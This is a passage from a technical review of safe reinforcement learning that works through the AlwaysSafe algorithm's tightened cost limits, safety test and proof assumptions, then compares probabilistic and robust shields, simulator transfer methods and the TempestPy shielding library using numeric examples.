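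In the example, the greedy policy planned for βĉ plays a in s10 with probability βĉ/L, so its worst-case cost is βĉU/L. It passes the test once β is at most L/U = 0.85/0.95 = 0.895. At that value it plays a with probability 0.1/0.95 = 0.105, at a true cost of 0.095, and earns 0.195. That recovers almost three quarters of the gap between the conservative policy's 0.18 and the best safe policy's 0.2.

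The untightened policy plays action a with probability ĉ/L, and the best tightened policy plays it with probability ĉ/U. Tightening therefore replaces the optimistic end of the interval, L, with the pessimistic end, U. The agent still plans optimistically about rewards.

### Getting the loop to stop

The printed algorithm doesn't quite reach 0.895. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the search goes like this:

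| Pass | β | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.1118 |
| 2 | 0.9412 | 0.1052 |
| 3 | 0.9152 | 0.1023 |
| 4 | 0.9038 | 0.1010 |
| 5 | 0.8987 | 0.1004 |
| 6 | 0.8965 | 0.1002 |

Each pass multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − αU/L, or about 0.44. The distance shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the worst-case cost stays above 0.1 and, in exact arithmetic, the loop would never end. On a computer, rounding will probably end it at some point, but every pass requires solving two linear programs.

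The loop needs a tolerance that keeps the worst-case cost at or below ĉ, because accepting a slightly higher cost would bring back the approximately safe test. The programmer can put a slightly lower target, such as 0.099, into the formula for β and leave the real limit in the stopping rule. The search then crosses the limit on its way to the target. In the example, it stops at the fifth pass with β = 0.890, and the policy earns 0.194, about 0.0005 less than the exact answer would.

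A larger step can have the same effect. With α = 1, the second value of β is 0.882, which is already low enough, and the return is 0.193. But early in training, even a step size of 0.5 can lower β much too far. Suppose the interval for p still runs from 0.4 to 1. The first greedy policy plays a in s10 with probability 0.25, and its worst-case cost is 0.25. The formula lowers β to 0.25, although 0.4 would have been enough. The new policy passes, but it plays a with probability 0.0625 and earns 0.156, less than the conservative policy's 0.18.

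Simão noticed this kind of loss in experiments, where the agent ran extremely cautious greedy policies in early episodes. The thesis adds a lower bound for β. When β falls to the bound, the agent stops tightening and runs the conservative policy. On a problem with three states, bounds between 0.7 and 0.9 kept the loss of reward close to the smallest observed, while on the two-step example any bound from 0 to 0.8 worked well. Simão leaves open how to choose the bound in a principled way. Another option would be to estimate the returns of both policies and run the one with the higher estimate. A wrong estimate would lose some reward but would not make the agent unsafe, because both policies are safe.

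The formula for β also divides by ĉ, so it is undefined when the limit is zero. Tightening a limit of zero would have no effect anyway, since zero times β is still zero.

### Keeping a conservative policy in reserve

When the interval is wider still, the search can skip every usable value of β. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 1, the first greedy policy plays a in s10 half of the time and has a worst-case cost of 0.5. The formula then gives β = 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. No policy has a negative expected cost, so the next program has no solution. The agent falls back on the conservative policy, although β = 0.2 would have produced a greedy policy that passes the test and earns 0.19.

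Simão and colleagues describe this fallback as a way to collect more data, which narrows the confidence set until a greedy policy can pass. That is sensible, but their pseudo-code has a gap. It reads the conservative policy from the abstract occupancies of the program it has just tried to solve, which has no solution. Depending on the software, the variables may be empty or may hold leftover numbers that satisfy none of the constraints. In the second case, the agent could run a policy with no guarantee when the fallback was supposed to keep it safe.

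The agent should therefore save the conservative policy from the first pass, when β was 1. This also avoids a second, smaller loss when the agent stops at a lower bound for β. The thesis version takes the conservative policy from the last solution, which it planned for a reduced limit. In the example, a bound of 0.9 would stop the search at the fifth pass. The conservative policy from that pass plays action a with probability 0.09 and earns 0.172, whereas the one from the first pass earns 0.18 and is just as safe.

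Even the first program can have no solution, for example if the margins are so narrow that no model within them agrees with the safety model. The agent can then use a conservative policy from an earlier episode, because that policy's safety never depended on the data. To have one available from the start, the designer can compute a policy from the safety model alone before training.

### How much data the switch takes

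A cheaper alternative to the search is a fixed factor. Simão and colleagues also tried a version that plans once for 0.9ĉ. The test has to use the full ĉ, since a greedy policy planned for 0.9ĉ could never pass a test at the same reduced limit. In the two-step example, this policy passes when L/U is at least 0.9. With an estimate of 0.9, that means

(0.9 − e)/(0.9 + e) ≥ 0.9, and hence e ≤ 0.09/1.9 = 0.047.

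The number of visits that this takes depends on the formula for the margin. For their experiments, Simão and colleagues used margins based on Bernstein's inequality, without the terms that depend on δ. In its usual form, such a margin after n visits to a state and action is

e = 1/n + √(P̂(1 − P̂)/n).

Estimates close to 0 or 1 vary less, so their margin is narrower. With P̂ = 0.9, the square root is 0.3/√n, and e falls to 0.047 after 77 visits. Reaching the margin of 0.05 from the worked example takes 71 visits. These margins are narrower than the theory requires, so a formal guarantee would require more visits.

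| Visits | Interval for p | Highest β that passes | Return with the best β | Return with the fixed factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.190 | 0.180 (test fails) |
| 71 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.195 | 0.180 (test fails) |
| 77 | 0.853 to 0.947 | 0.90 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 1,091 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.199 | 0.191 |

The table assumes that the estimate is exactly 0.9 throughout and that an agent with the fixed factor plans its conservative policy separately for the full limit.

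With the search, the return keeps rising towards 0.2 as the interval narrows. With the fixed factor, the return is highest at the switch and then falls. At 77 visits, the optimistic assumption about p happens to use up about half of the allowance that the factor holds back. As the interval narrows, this effect disappears, and the agent ends up playing a in s10 with probability 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, for a return of 0.19. More data will not bring it any closer to the best safe policy.

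The agent needs about 154 episodes, because it has to try each of the two actions in the first step about 77 times. It keeps a separate count for each action because it doesn't know that both lead to s10 with the same probability. The optimistic program tends to choose the action it has tried less, since a wider margin allows a lower p and thus a higher predicted return, and the conservative policy copies this choice. In the experiment by Simão and colleagues, the agent with the fixed factor switched after about 500 episodes. They recalculated the policy only when the count of some state-action pair had doubled, which saves computing time but can delay the switch after the agent has enough data to make it.

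An agent can also switch back. Suppose 70 of the first 77 visits for an action led to s10. The estimate is then 0.909, L/U is 0.904, and the greedy policy with the fixed factor passes. If the next three visits all lead to s11, the estimate falls to 0.875, L/U falls to 0.893, and the policy planned from the new data fails. AlwaysSafe would return to the conservative policy at its next calculation, but continuing with the greedy policy that passed earlier would be just as safe. The probability 1 − δ applies jointly to all the confidence sets built during training, so if the earlier set contained the true model, that policy remains within the limit.

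## What the safety proof assumes and what it leaves unproved

The formal guarantee behind the switch is Theorem 4.4 in the AlwaysSafe paper. If the safety model is exact, the violation regret is zero with probability at least 1 − δ. In the supplement to the paper, Simão and colleagues prove this for three versions of the agent:

1. An agent that always runs the conservative policy is safe because the safety model predicts that policy's cost exactly.
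2. An agent that uses the plain test runs the greedy policy only if its worst-case cost is at most ĉ. If the confidence set contains the true model, the true cost can't be higher than the worst-case cost. When the test fails, the agent runs the conservative policy, which is safe by the first argument.
3. For an agent that tightens the limit, the second argument applies unchanged, because β affects only how the agent plans and not how it tests.

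The conservative policy's safety does not depend on the data, whereas a greedy policy that has passed the test is safe with probability 1 − δ. The two policies also depend on different premises:

| Premise | Does the conservative policy depend on it? | Does the tested greedy policy depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The costs in the safety model are right | yes | yes |
| The transition probabilities in the safety model are right | yes | not with the printed test |
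| The confidence set contains the true model | no | yes |
| Episodes start from the assumed distribution | yes, over abstract states | yes, over ground states |
| The solver is accurate | only in satisfying the constraints | yes, in finding the maximum |
| A safe policy exists | yes | no |

### Errors in the safety model

The second row of the table arises because the printed test omits an equation that would have tied the test to the safety model's transition probabilities. The omission delays the switch, but it also prevents a wrong probability in the safety model from helping an unsafe greedy policy pass. The conservative policy lacks this protection, so it may be the more dangerous of the two if the designer got these probabilities wrong. Adding the equation makes both policies depend on the same probabilities.

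A practitioner can look for errors in the safety model by comparing its costs and transition probabilities with the data for each abstract state and action. The practitioner has to check each merged ground state separately, because errors can cancel in the average, as they would for a robot that spends half its time in the lab. Even then, the data can reveal errors only in states the agent has visited, so data from a robot that has tidied only in the lab won't reveal any error in a model that leaves out location.

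The planning program's first pass, with β = 1, must have a solution if the safety model is exact, the confidence set contains the true model, and a safe policy exists, because the true model and the safe policy together satisfy every constraint. If the first pass has no solution, at least one of these assumptions is false. The published algorithm then falls back on the conservative policy, as it does when β becomes too small. After a failure on the first pass, it would be wiser to stop training and look for the cause, because the conservative policy depends entirely on the safety model, which may be wrong.

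### Episode starts

The proof for the conservative policy is an induction over the steps of an episode, beginning with μ, the distribution of starting states. The test also uses μ, and both programs treat it as known exactly. Efroni and colleagues did not need to estimate μ because their episodes always begin in the same state.

Suppose half of the office robot's episodes start with a messy lab and have an expected cost of 2, while the other half start with a tidy lab and have an expected cost of 0. The overall expected cost is 1, so the policy is safe for a limit of 1. If a busy month makes three quarters of the episodes start with a messy lab, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.5. The practitioner can detect this change by recording the starting states and comparing their frequencies with μ. For the greedy policy, the practitioner can also add an artificial first step that leads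 to the starting state, so that the agent estimates μ like any other transition probability, with a margin. The conservative policy still needs the correct distribution over abstract states in advance.

Each episode must also start afresh. If the robot finds the lab as it left it the day before, the distribution of starting states depends on the policies it has run, and μ no longer describes it. A correlation between the last state of one episode and the first state of the next would show this. The theory relies heavily on resets. Efroni and colleagues mention a related method for an average-reward objective that has to assume the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can never permanently lose access to part of it.

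### Solver errors and impossible limits

If the solver stops early on the planning program, the agent may get a plan with less reward, but the conservative policy is still safe as long as the plan satisfies the constraints. Stopping early is dangerous in the test, which computes a maximum, because the solver can return a cost that is too low and let an unsafe policy pass. A safer test uses the dual program, a companion problem in which every valid solution gives an upper bound on the maximum. If that bound is at most ĉ, the policy passes, even if the solver hasn't finished. Solvers also allow small constraint violations, so the programmer should compare the result with a number slightly below ĉ.

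This matters more for large problems, where Simão warns that the state space may be too big to write out the full linear program and suggests adding constraints or variables gradually. Leaving out a constraint can only raise the maximum in the test, so the test stays conservative, but leaving out a variable can lower the maximum, which removes the guarantee.

The theorem also requires that a safe policy exist, although its statement omits this condition. Efroni and colleagues list it as an explicit assumption. With an exact safety model, the designer can check it before training by finding the policy with the lowest expected cost and comparing that cost with the limit. If the office robot always starts with the lab at tidiness 0, the first step costs 1 whatever it does, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.5.

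### A guarantee for all episodes at once

The supplement's proof for the tested policies covers only one confidence set, and therefore one episode. The theorem covers all of training, so it requires all the confidence sets to contain the true model at once. If each set instead had its own 5% chance of missing the true model, the expected number of misses over 5,000 episodes would be 250. Not every miss would lead to a violation, but the guarantee would not cover those episodes.

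The guarantee also has to hold for all states and actions at once, because optimistic planning tends to select actions whose estimates are wrong. In the two-step example, the planner favors whichever first action has the lowest plausible p, so if one of the two estimates is too low, the planner probably chooses that action.

AlwaysSafe takes its theoretical margins from OptCMDP. For a transition probability with estimate P̂ after n visits, the margin is

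e = 2√(P̂(1 − P̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n), with L = ln(6SAHK/δ).

The logarithm makes the confidence bounds hold jointly. Efroni and colleagues start from a version of Bernstein's inequality that bounds the chance of an error for one particular transition, time step, episode and number of visits. There are S² × A possible transitions, H time steps, K episodes and up to K visits, which makes S²AHK² combinations. They allow each combination a failure probability of δ′/(SAHK)², so the total is at most δ′, even if the failures depend on one another. They set δ′ to δ/3 and use the other two thirds of δ to cover errors in the estimated costs and in the number of visits. The safety of AlwaysSafe doesn't depend on either of those, so its chance of failure is at most δ/3.

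Joint coverage widens the margin less than one might expect. In the two-step example, which has six states (counting the final ones) and two actions, setting δ = 0.05 gives an L of 8.0 for a single episode and 16.5 for 5,000 episodes. The main term of the margin grows with the square root of L, so it increases by only 44%. The designer has to choose K before training but can set it high, since doubling K adds just 0.7 to L.

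OptCMDP keeps a separate count for each time step, whereas AlwaysSafe combines them. A state-action pair can then have up to HK visits, but there is only one estimate for all H steps, so the number of combinations stays the same. Combining the counts assumes that the transition probabilities are equal at every step of an episode and stay constant throughout training. Motors wear out, for example, and data from a new motor may give a confident but wrong estimate for an old one.

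Such failures are hard to detect from the total cost. In the two-step example, a greedy policy with a true cost of 0.106 exceeds the limit of 0.1 in every episode, but the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 10,000 episodes. The confidence sets are more informative. If the guarantee holds, they all contain the true model, so the intervals for any one probability must overlap. If two of them don't, at least one was wrong or the environment changed.

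Another risk comes from Simão's assumption that the agent knows which transitions are possible. If the designer rules out a transition that can happen, the confidence set excludes the true model from the start, whatever the value of δ. The agent should therefore report any transition it observes that the designer had ruled out.

### Narrower margins in the experiments

The experiments used narrower margins than these, which do not depend on δ, as Simão and colleagues state in the supplement. The earlier figure of 77 visits comes from those narrower margins. With an estimate of 0.9, the theoretical margin after 77 visits is still 1.28, which rules out no probability between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.047, the margin at which an agent that plans for 0.9ĉ can switch, only after about 5,400 visits. Since the agent has to try both actions in the first step, the switch would take about 10,800 episodes,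 more than twice the 5,000 in the experiment. With a good search for β, the agent could switch earlier.

The experimental margins are also too narrow to support a high probability of safety. As n grows, they approach one standard error. After 1,091 visits, when the interval typically runs from 0.89 to 0.91, the upper end is below the true p about one time in eight for any given action. When that happens, an agent that tightens the limit only as much as it must will slightly exceed the original limit. If the estimate is 1.5 standard errors too low, the expected cost is 0.1003.

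The published graphs would not show such an excess because they average the expected cost over 100 runs, so runs below the limit can offset the few above it. The average stays under 0.1 because most intervals contain p. This suggests that any violations are small, but it does not test the theorem's guarantee of zero violation regret within a run.

Few of the experiments exercise the safety test. On the cliff grid, the conservative and greedy policies are identical. On the taxi problem, Simão ran the conservative policy and a greedy policy without the safety test, but no version that switches from one to the other. The three-state problem has no randomness in its transitions, and the greedy policy stayed within the limit even without the test. The remaining experiments are the two-step example and the cost chain, a longer problem built on the same idea.

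### No proof about reward

Theorem 4.4 guarantees only safety, and an agent that ran the conservative policy forever would satisfy it. The 2021 paper introduces AlwaysSafe as an algorithm that learns the optimal policy. In the thesis, Simão changed this sentence to say that the algorithm computes a policy, but still concluded that it eventually reaches the optimal one. The evidence that it reaches the optimal policy is experimental.

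Simão and colleagues conjecture a bound on the lost reward, but for an agent that runs the greedy policy in every episode without testing it. They expect the bound to carry over from OptCMDP because the assumptions are the same. This is plausible because the predicted return in OptCMDP is at least as high as that of the best safe policy, so the agent loses no more than the difference between the predicted and actual returns of the policy it runs. That difference depends on the margins in the states the policy visits, which shrink with each visit. The argument still holds when an exact safety model is added, because the best safe policy still satisfies all the constraints.

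Switching causes a problem when the test fails, because the agent has predicted the return of the greedy policy but runs the conservative one. Its data may then come from states that have little to do with the prediction. Tightening the limit to βĉ causes a different problem, since the best safe policy may need the full limit and so be excluded from the plan. The predicted return can then be lower than the best safe return. A proof for the switching agents would need a new argument to handle both problems.

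The search for β gave encouraging results on the problems where Simão tried it. Over 10,000 episodes of the two-step example, an agent that always ran the conservative policy lost about 200 units of reward compared with the best safe policy, or 0.02 per episode. An agent using the search with its best settings lost only 12.5 in total. The experiment again used the narrow margins, which let the agent learn from far fewer visits than the theory requires.

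### Data from the conservative policy

Until a greedy policy passes the test, all new data come from the conservative policy. Each abstract occupancy is a sum of ground occupancies, so if the greedy plan includes an action in one ground state, the conservative policy takes that action with positive probability in all the states merged with it. In states outside the plan, the greedy policy can match the conservative one. The conservative policy can therefore reach every state that the greedy policy can reach, but it may do so very rarely.

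Suppose the two-step example comes after a corridor with ten doors, one per step. Each door has two buttons, and a light that is red or green with equal probability shows which button opens it. If the agent presses the wrong button, it stays locked out and earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button has no cost, while action a has a cost of 1 in the last step, wherever the agent is. The cost depends only on the step and the action, so the safety model leaves out the lights and the doors.

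Suppose also that the agent has learned what the lights mean and has 25 visits for each of the two actions after the last door, which puts p between 0.80 and 1.00. The greedy policy uses the lights and gets through every time. The conservative policy has no access to them, so it averages over red and green and presses each button with probability one half. On average, it passes all ten doors once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes. An agent with the fixed factor of 0.9 needs 77 visits for each action, or 104 more in total. The greedy policy would collect these in 104 episodes, while the conservative policy would take about 106,000. With three colours and three buttons, the conservative policy would get through once in 59,049 episodes.

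Tightening can avoid most of this delay. When the interval for p is 0.80 to 1.00, a greedy policy planned for 0.8ĉ passes the test. That policy also reads the lights, so it collects useful data in every episode and earns more. But if the interval is 0.2 to 1, the search as printed skips every usable β, and the agent is back to one useful episode in 1,024. An exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying unfamiliar actions, can shorten the delay if the conservative policy can follow it.

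A lower bound on β can bring the delay back. Simão found that with a bound of 0.99 on the three-state problem, the agent began to approach the best return only after 100 episodes. Simão suggests that running the conservative policy for too long may keep the agent from exploring particular ground states.

Simão designed the cost chain to measure exploration. The agent has to advance through 20 positions to collect a large reward, and can return to the start at any time for a small one. Q-learning, a standard method without a safety limit, failed to find the best policy, while AlwaysSafe with tightening found it and stayed within the limit. But the chain is much easier for the conservative policy than the ten doors. The safety model ignores one binary variable, which determines whether action a or action b earns a small reward. Both actions move the agent forward regardless of that variable,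 so the conservative policy can get through the whole chain without seeing it.

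## When the safety model is approximate or must be learned

The safety of AlwaysSafe's conservative policy depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the safety model, most of which will be estimates. If the estimates are good, the designer can set a stricter cost limit to allow for errors in them. If they are poor or missing, the agent has to learn the safety model from data, which somebody must first collect safely.

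### How model error becomes cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the error in a predicted return or cost when the model is slightly wrong. The error in a transition can be measured by total variation distance, the amount of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. If a robot's move succeeds with probability 0.90 and the model gives it 0.91, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

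Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the model and the real environment, meaning the probability that their distributions over states have in common. The overlap is complete at the start of an episode, and each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of it. After t steps, the misplaced probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is never more than tε. The expected cost of the next step can be wrong by that amount times the largest step cost. Adding up the steps of an episode gives

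error in expected cost ≤ ε × largest step cost × H(H − 1)/2.

(Lobel and Parr add up absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance, so their ε is twice this one.)

Suppose an episode has 15 steps and, as on the cliff grid, each step has a cost of up to 2 and the limit is 2. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 2 × 105 = 2.1, so an error of one percentage point per transition can add up to more than the whole limit.

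Lobel and Parr prove that their overlap bound is tight using a pair of two-state models, and the same construction works for costs. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will stay in a zero-cost state forever, but in reality it slips with probability 0.01 per step into a state that costs 2 per step and that it can't leave. The predicted cost is 0 and the true expected cost over 15 steps is 2.01, which is exactly the error the overlap bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that because the bound is tight, sharper analysis of the error won't help, and the way models are trained should change instead.

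The simple formula greatly overestimates the possible error when ε is large. The office robot's five-state model, which left out location, has an ε of 1. Over ten steps, the formula gives a possible error of 45, although an episode's total cost cannot exceed 10. The overlap version gives 9, which was the actual error.

If the step costs are also uncertain, the designer has to add H times their largest error. If the agent can incur the cost only once, as with a fall that ends the episode, the error grows with H instead of H². The model's estimate of the chance of a fall is then off by at most Hε, or 0.15 in the example.

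### Holding back part of the limit

Call the bound Δ. If the designer plans with a limit of ĉ − Δ in the approximate model, the true expected cost of the resulting policy is at most ĉ. This is tightening by a fixed amount, and the amount depends heavily on ε:

| ε | Δ for 15 steps costing up to 2 | What is left of a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.21 | 1.79 |
| 0.005 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 2.10 | nothing |

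The method can fail before Δ reaches ĉ. If the lowest predicted cost of any policy is 1, an ε of 0.005 is already too large, because no policy has a predicted cost of 0.95 or less. The designer then needs shorter episodes or a better model. Halving the episode length H cuts Δ to about a quarter. Improving the model takes many trials. For a move that succeeds nine times in ten, a 95% interval of ±0.01 takes about 3,500 trials for every state and action, and one of ±0.001 takes about 350,000.

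The fixed margin also gives up reward unnecessarily, because it is set as if every error pushed the agent towards the highest-cost state. In the two-step example, an estimate of 0.9 with a margin of 0.05 gives Δ = 0.05, half the limit. The agent would then play a in s10 with probability 0.056 and earn 0.15, less than the conservative policy's 0.18. AlwaysSafe with tightening earned 0.195 from the same data, because its test calculates how much an error in p affects the policy being tested. A fixed margin is therefore mainly a quick check on whether a model is good enough. When data are available, it's better to carry the uncertainty about each transition through the calculation.

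### Giving the agent a budget of risk

Shields can do this, but the first step is a shield for a model that is exactly right. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows the safety-relevant transition probabilities. Their agent may reach an unsafe state with at most a given probability. That is a cost limit in disguise: the first visit to an unsafe state costs 1, and ĉ is the permitted probability. The shield works as follows:

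1. For every state, calculate the minimum risk, which is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there under any policy. A slight overestimate is fine.
2. Give the agent a risk budget of ĉ at the start. If the minimum risk of the starting state is higher than ĉ, no safe policy exists.
3. At each step, let the agent choose an action together with a new budget for each possible next state. The new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must average no more than the present budget, and none may be below the minimum risk of its state.

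For example, a robot with a risk budget of 0.05 might consider a shortcut that leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to a ledge with probability 0.1. The minimum risk is 0 in the corridor and 0.3 on the ledge. The ledge therefore needs a budget of at least 0.3, which uses 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the robot's budget. The robot can assign the remaining 0.02 to the corridor, giving it a budget of 0.02/0.9 ≈ 0.022, or to the ledge, raising its budget to 0.3 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.5. If the minimum risk on the ledge were 0.6, the shortcut would need 0.06, which exceeds the robot's budget. The shield would still permit the shortcut with probability 5/6, provided the robot took a riskless action the rest of the time.

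The safety proof uses only the rule about averages. The expected budget never rises during an episode, and an unsafe state has a minimum risk of 1, so the agent can enter an unsafe state only with a budget of 1. The probability that it ever enters one is therefore at most the initial budget.

Any learning algorithm can train inside the shield, because every choice the shield permits keeps the overall risk within ĉ. Value iteration computes the minimum risks by updating the states one by one from the values of their successors, which avoids the large linear programs of AlwaysSafe. The experiments ranged from a problem with 81 states to a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000, even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the permitted risk, set between 0.001 and 0.05, throughout training and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained learning.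 It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in two bridge-crossing tasks where the direct route was too dangerous.

### Learning the probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Its method replaces each probability with an interval learned from samples and guards against the worst combination of values in those intervals.

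Each interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution and so holds for any number of samples. To make all intervals correct at once with probability 0.95, the method divides the remaining 0.05 among all the transitions. The shield then uses the same two rules as before, except that the minimum risks and the average of the new budgets assume the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield permits is safe in the real environment, during training and afterwards.

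One of the test environments, a grid with bombs, shows why the intervals matter. It has 225 states and five actions, and an agent that tries to move in one direction slips in each of the other four with probability 0.025. If one of those slips would hit a bomb, the agent has a 78% chance of not seeing it in 10 samples, and a shield built on the observed frequencies would then treat the move as harmless. With up to five next states for each action, the grid has about 5,600 possible transitions. At the confidence level needed for that many transitions, an interval based on zero slips in 10 samples extends up to 0.71. Its upper end falls to 0.12 after 100 samples and to 0.012 after 1,000, so the shield starts very strict and loosens as the data rule out high probabilities of hitting a bomb.

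Never observing a transition doesn't prove that it is impossible. The designer must either list the possible transitions, as Simão does, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. With the second option, the method collects samples until the probability left for an unseen transition is below that minimum. For a deterministic action in the bomb grid and an assumed minimum of 0.01, I calculate that this takes about 1,600 samples.

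The shield can also act on an abstract safety model. The designer then has to know which variables matter for safety but not the transition probabilities, which is much less than AlwaysSafe requires. Choosing the wrong variables is still just as dangerous, however many samples the agent has.

### What the abstraction still costs

In the two-step example, if action a counts as the unsafe event, a shield on the safety model allows a with probability at most 0.1 in the merged state. The agent can still tell s10 from s11, so it can use the whole allowance in s10 and play b in s11. It earns 0.19 from the first episode on, without any test or switch.

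| Method | Return when p is between 0.85 and 0.95 | Return with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy of AlwaysSafe | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shield on the safety model | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AlwaysSafe with the best tightening | 0.195 | 0.20 |
| Robust shield on the ground model | 0.195 | 0.20 |

The returns in the table are for a true p of 0.9. The last two rows have the same return because both methods play a in s10 with probability 0.1/0.95. The shield on the safety model can't match that return because it can't transfer the unused allowance from s11 to s10. The optimality theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues doesn't cover this two-step example, because it requires that the sequence of abstract states and actions always reveal the exact ground states.

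When the condition holds, the loss of reward depends on the model error relative to the slack of a cautious, robustly safe policy. The proof mixes enough of this cautious policy into the best safe policy to stay within the permitted risk. If the learned model could overstate the best policy's risk by 0.01 and the cautious policy has a slack of 0.04, the cautious policy's share of the mixture must be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth. More slack or more data reduces that share.

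### The experiments with learned shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of three environments:

| Environment | States in the shield's model | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited use of the fast setting | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming with a danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid | 225 | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid, must reach a medic after a bomb | 4,950 | 0.99 |
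| Pacman | 4,624 | 0.95 |
| Pacman with slippery moves | 4,624 | 0.5 |

Abstraction made a large difference in two of them. The second streaming problem has 44,440 full states because the agent also observes how full the data buffer is, which affects only the reward. In Pacman, the coins alone can be in up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) configurations for each combination of Pacman's and the ghost's positions.

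The experiments used 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required probability wherever they could be built. Shields built on observed frequencies often missed it with small and moderate samples, even though their agents sometimes earned high rewards, as in Pacman. With very few samples in slippery Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement, so training couldn't begin. As the samples increased, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the true probabilities.

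This is good evidence that point estimates are dangerous, but weaker evidence that the robust shields meet the strictest limits. Each result averages three training runs with 15 evaluation episodes per run, or 45 episodes in total. A policy that is safe in only 95% of episodes would get through all 45 without a violation about one time in ten, so this test can't confirm that a shield meets a requirement of 0.99, and that claim has to rest on the proof. Four of the six environments allow a violation in half of all episodes, which would be far too lenient for a machine near people.

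The software is also more conservative than the theory requires. It gives every next state its minimum risk plus the same extra amount, instead of searching over all ways to divide the risk budget. For the robot considering the shortcut, the budgets are 0.02 for the corridor and 0.32 for the ledge, even if the extra risk would be more useful in one place than the other.

### Where the first safe data come from

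In these experiments, the samples came from a simulator that could try any action in any state. The bomb grid experiment used 22.5 million samples, 20,000 for each of 1,125 state-action pairs. A real robot would have to stand next to the bombs to collect many of them. The 2025 shield has the same problem, because violations can occur while the agent gathers data to estimate the minimum risks, unless it already has a safe policy that also explores.

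Training in a simulator avoids real-world danger, but the safety guarantee then applies only to the simulator. More simulated samples narrow the intervals around the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. A designer who can bound the difference could widen every set of probabilities by that amount, but finding the bound requires real data or solid engineering knowledge.

*SPiDR* (2025) trains a policy entirely in simulation so that it should meet the cost limit in its first real episode. It runs simulators with different physical parameters and adds a penalty to the cost where their next-state predictions disagree. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses policies trained this way as safe starting points for further learning, and reports near-optimal results without violations. In those tests, though, the "real" environment was another simulator with different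 motor settings. If a real machine falls outside the range the simulators cover, their agreement is little evidence that their predictions are accurate.

Real data from a policy that already runs safely provide a firmer basis for testing a new one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train a candidate policy in a simulator and test it using only data from the safe policy. They weight each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the same actions. If the safe policy chose an action with probability 0.1 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.2, the cost that follows counts double. The weighted average estimates the candidate's cost in the real environment, so a simulator that produces bad candidates can waste data but can't invalidate the test.

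The method is limited because the weights multiply over the steps. Ten actions in a row that are each twice as likely under the candidate as under the safe policy give a weight of 1,024. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights and anchor the candidate to the safe policy during training. Cutting off large weights makes the candidate look safer than it is, so the cap is harmless only if the weights never reach it. The average weight is a useful check because it falls below 1 when the cap removes something. The data also can't be used to evaluate a candidate that takes actions the safe policy never takes.

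Some designers know which next states are possible but not how likely they are. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety model that lists only the possible successors of each state and action. Their shield permits an action only if every successor still allows a safe continuation, and otherwise takes a safe action from a controller that they assume is given. The safety model requires no samples, and the shield rules out violations as long as the list is complete. But because the shield ignores probabilities, it forbids an action with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a state with no safe continuation, just as it would if the chance were even. In the two-step example, such a shield would forbid action a and leave the agent with a return of 0.1.

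### Building a shield with existing software

A practitioner with a small safety model doesn't have to program any of this from scratch. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for training environments. The work has three stages:

1. Write the safety model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. For grid worlds built with the companion library MiniGridSafe, the software writes it automatically.
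2. Specify the unsafe states and a risk threshold. Before training, the library calculates the risk of each action in each state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. Write a function that translates each observation into a state of the safety model, and put the shield around the training environment.

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield removes risky actions from the available set, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle a restricted set. A post-shield replaces a risky choice with a safer one. It works with any learning algorithm but may distort what the agent learns, because the outcome comes from an action the agent didn't choose.

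The threshold applies to each decision separately, so risk can accumulate over an episode. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise leads back to a safe place. A threshold of 0.01 permits it at every step, and an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of disaster. The 2025 shield's risk budget prevents this by deducting each action's risk from the remaining budget. TempestPy also permits the least risky actions when none meets the threshold, so a low threshold doesn't bound the risk of the whole episode.

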